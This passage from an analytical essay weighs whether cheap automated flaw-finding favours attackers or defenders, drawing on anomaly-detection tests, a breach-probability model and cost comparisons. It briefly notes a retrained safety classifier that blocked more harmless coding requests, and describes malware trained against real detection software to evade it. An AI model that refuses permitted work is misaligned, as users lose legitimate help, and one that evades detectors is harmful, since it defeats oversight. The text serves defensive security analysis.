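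Luo also applied the method to public records of simulated attacks on Windows computers. It flagged between 23% and 87% of the attack events, depending on the machine, and did worst when the attackers behaved most like ordinary users. This supports the general idea that attackers defeat a baseline by imitating normal behaviour. About a week after training, the method also wrongly flagged 5% to 24% of events on machines that weren't under attack. An early version trained on one computer flagged 92% of ordinary events on another until Luo recalibrated it. As with personal spam filters, local training makes an attacker's knowledge harder to reuse, but the defender has to repeat the work on every machine.

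On the whole, Luo's data support watching several dimensions at once, since the baseline caught what the timing check had missed. They don't show that an attacker has to match every dimension. In most of the tests, the same researcher created both the malware and the detector.

### Who gains from cheap search

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry association, makes the case that attackers have the advantage today. In its model, an attacker can reach a target by many paths, each protected by several layers of defence. If b is the chance of getting past a layer, the chance of a breach is

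P = 1 − Π(1 − Πb),

where the inner product runs over the layers on a path and the outer one over all paths. With three layers and a 10% chance of passing each, a single path works 0.1% of the time. With 100 such paths, the attacker has a 9.5% chance that at least one works.

In the model, a person with time to try five paths would have a 0.5% chance of getting through, while a program that tries all 100 would have a 9.5% chance. If the defender adds a fourth layer of the same strength to every path, the program's chance falls to 1%. The paper describes its numbers as illustrations, not measurements, and notes that real paths are rarely independent.

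The association mainly advises defenders to put stronger barriers in attackers' way, because they can't rely on repairing flaws faster than attackers exploit them. AI can find flaws for defenders too, but this helps only those who can fix them. Suppose a program finds ten flaws a week and a team can fix two. The backlog of known flaws then grows by eight a week, and an attacker with a similar program can find many of them. Curl's developers were in roughly this position in 2026, when accurate reports arrived faster than they could assess them.

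Luo takes the opposite view, that defenders learn faster, because they can train on millions of stored events while an attacker has to test each idea on a live system and risk exposure. Luo puts the difference at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. But Luo's own malware trained in a private laboratory with real detection software and so learned without alerting anyone, which weakens the argument. Defenders have this advantage only if attackers can't get a good enough copy of the defence to practise on. The poor results from searching on a substitute model suggest that the quality of the copy can matter a great deal.

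Defenders can also search for gaps before they release a system. In Anderson's example, Brian probably missed Paddy's bug despite far more testing, because each side found bugs at random among a million. Programs that converge on the same attacks would overlap much more in what they find. A defender who first runs the software attackers are likely to use could close many of the gaps those attackers would have found, although people with unusual ideas would still find others.

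A defender may not need the most capable model to search for gaps. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) compares spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model with spending it on fewer queries from one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. The worst behaviours the two models were expected to find were often about equally likely to recur. The result also applies to attackers, so when both sides have similar programs, budget size may matter more than model quality.

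Searching first helps little if repairs come too slowly. In the opening example, a search costs $100 and a repair costs $20,000. At those prices, finding 100 exploits costs $10,000, and repairing them one by one costs $2 million. If each update stops 20 of them, the repairs cost $100,000. Automatic retraining can reduce the cost further, but someone still has to check that the new version doesn't block too many legitimate users. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

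Cheap search for flaws therefore seems to favour defenders who run a system centrally, can retrain it quickly and can keep attackers from practising on a copy. It favours attackers when people must repair each flaw by hand and thousands of organisations must then install the repair.
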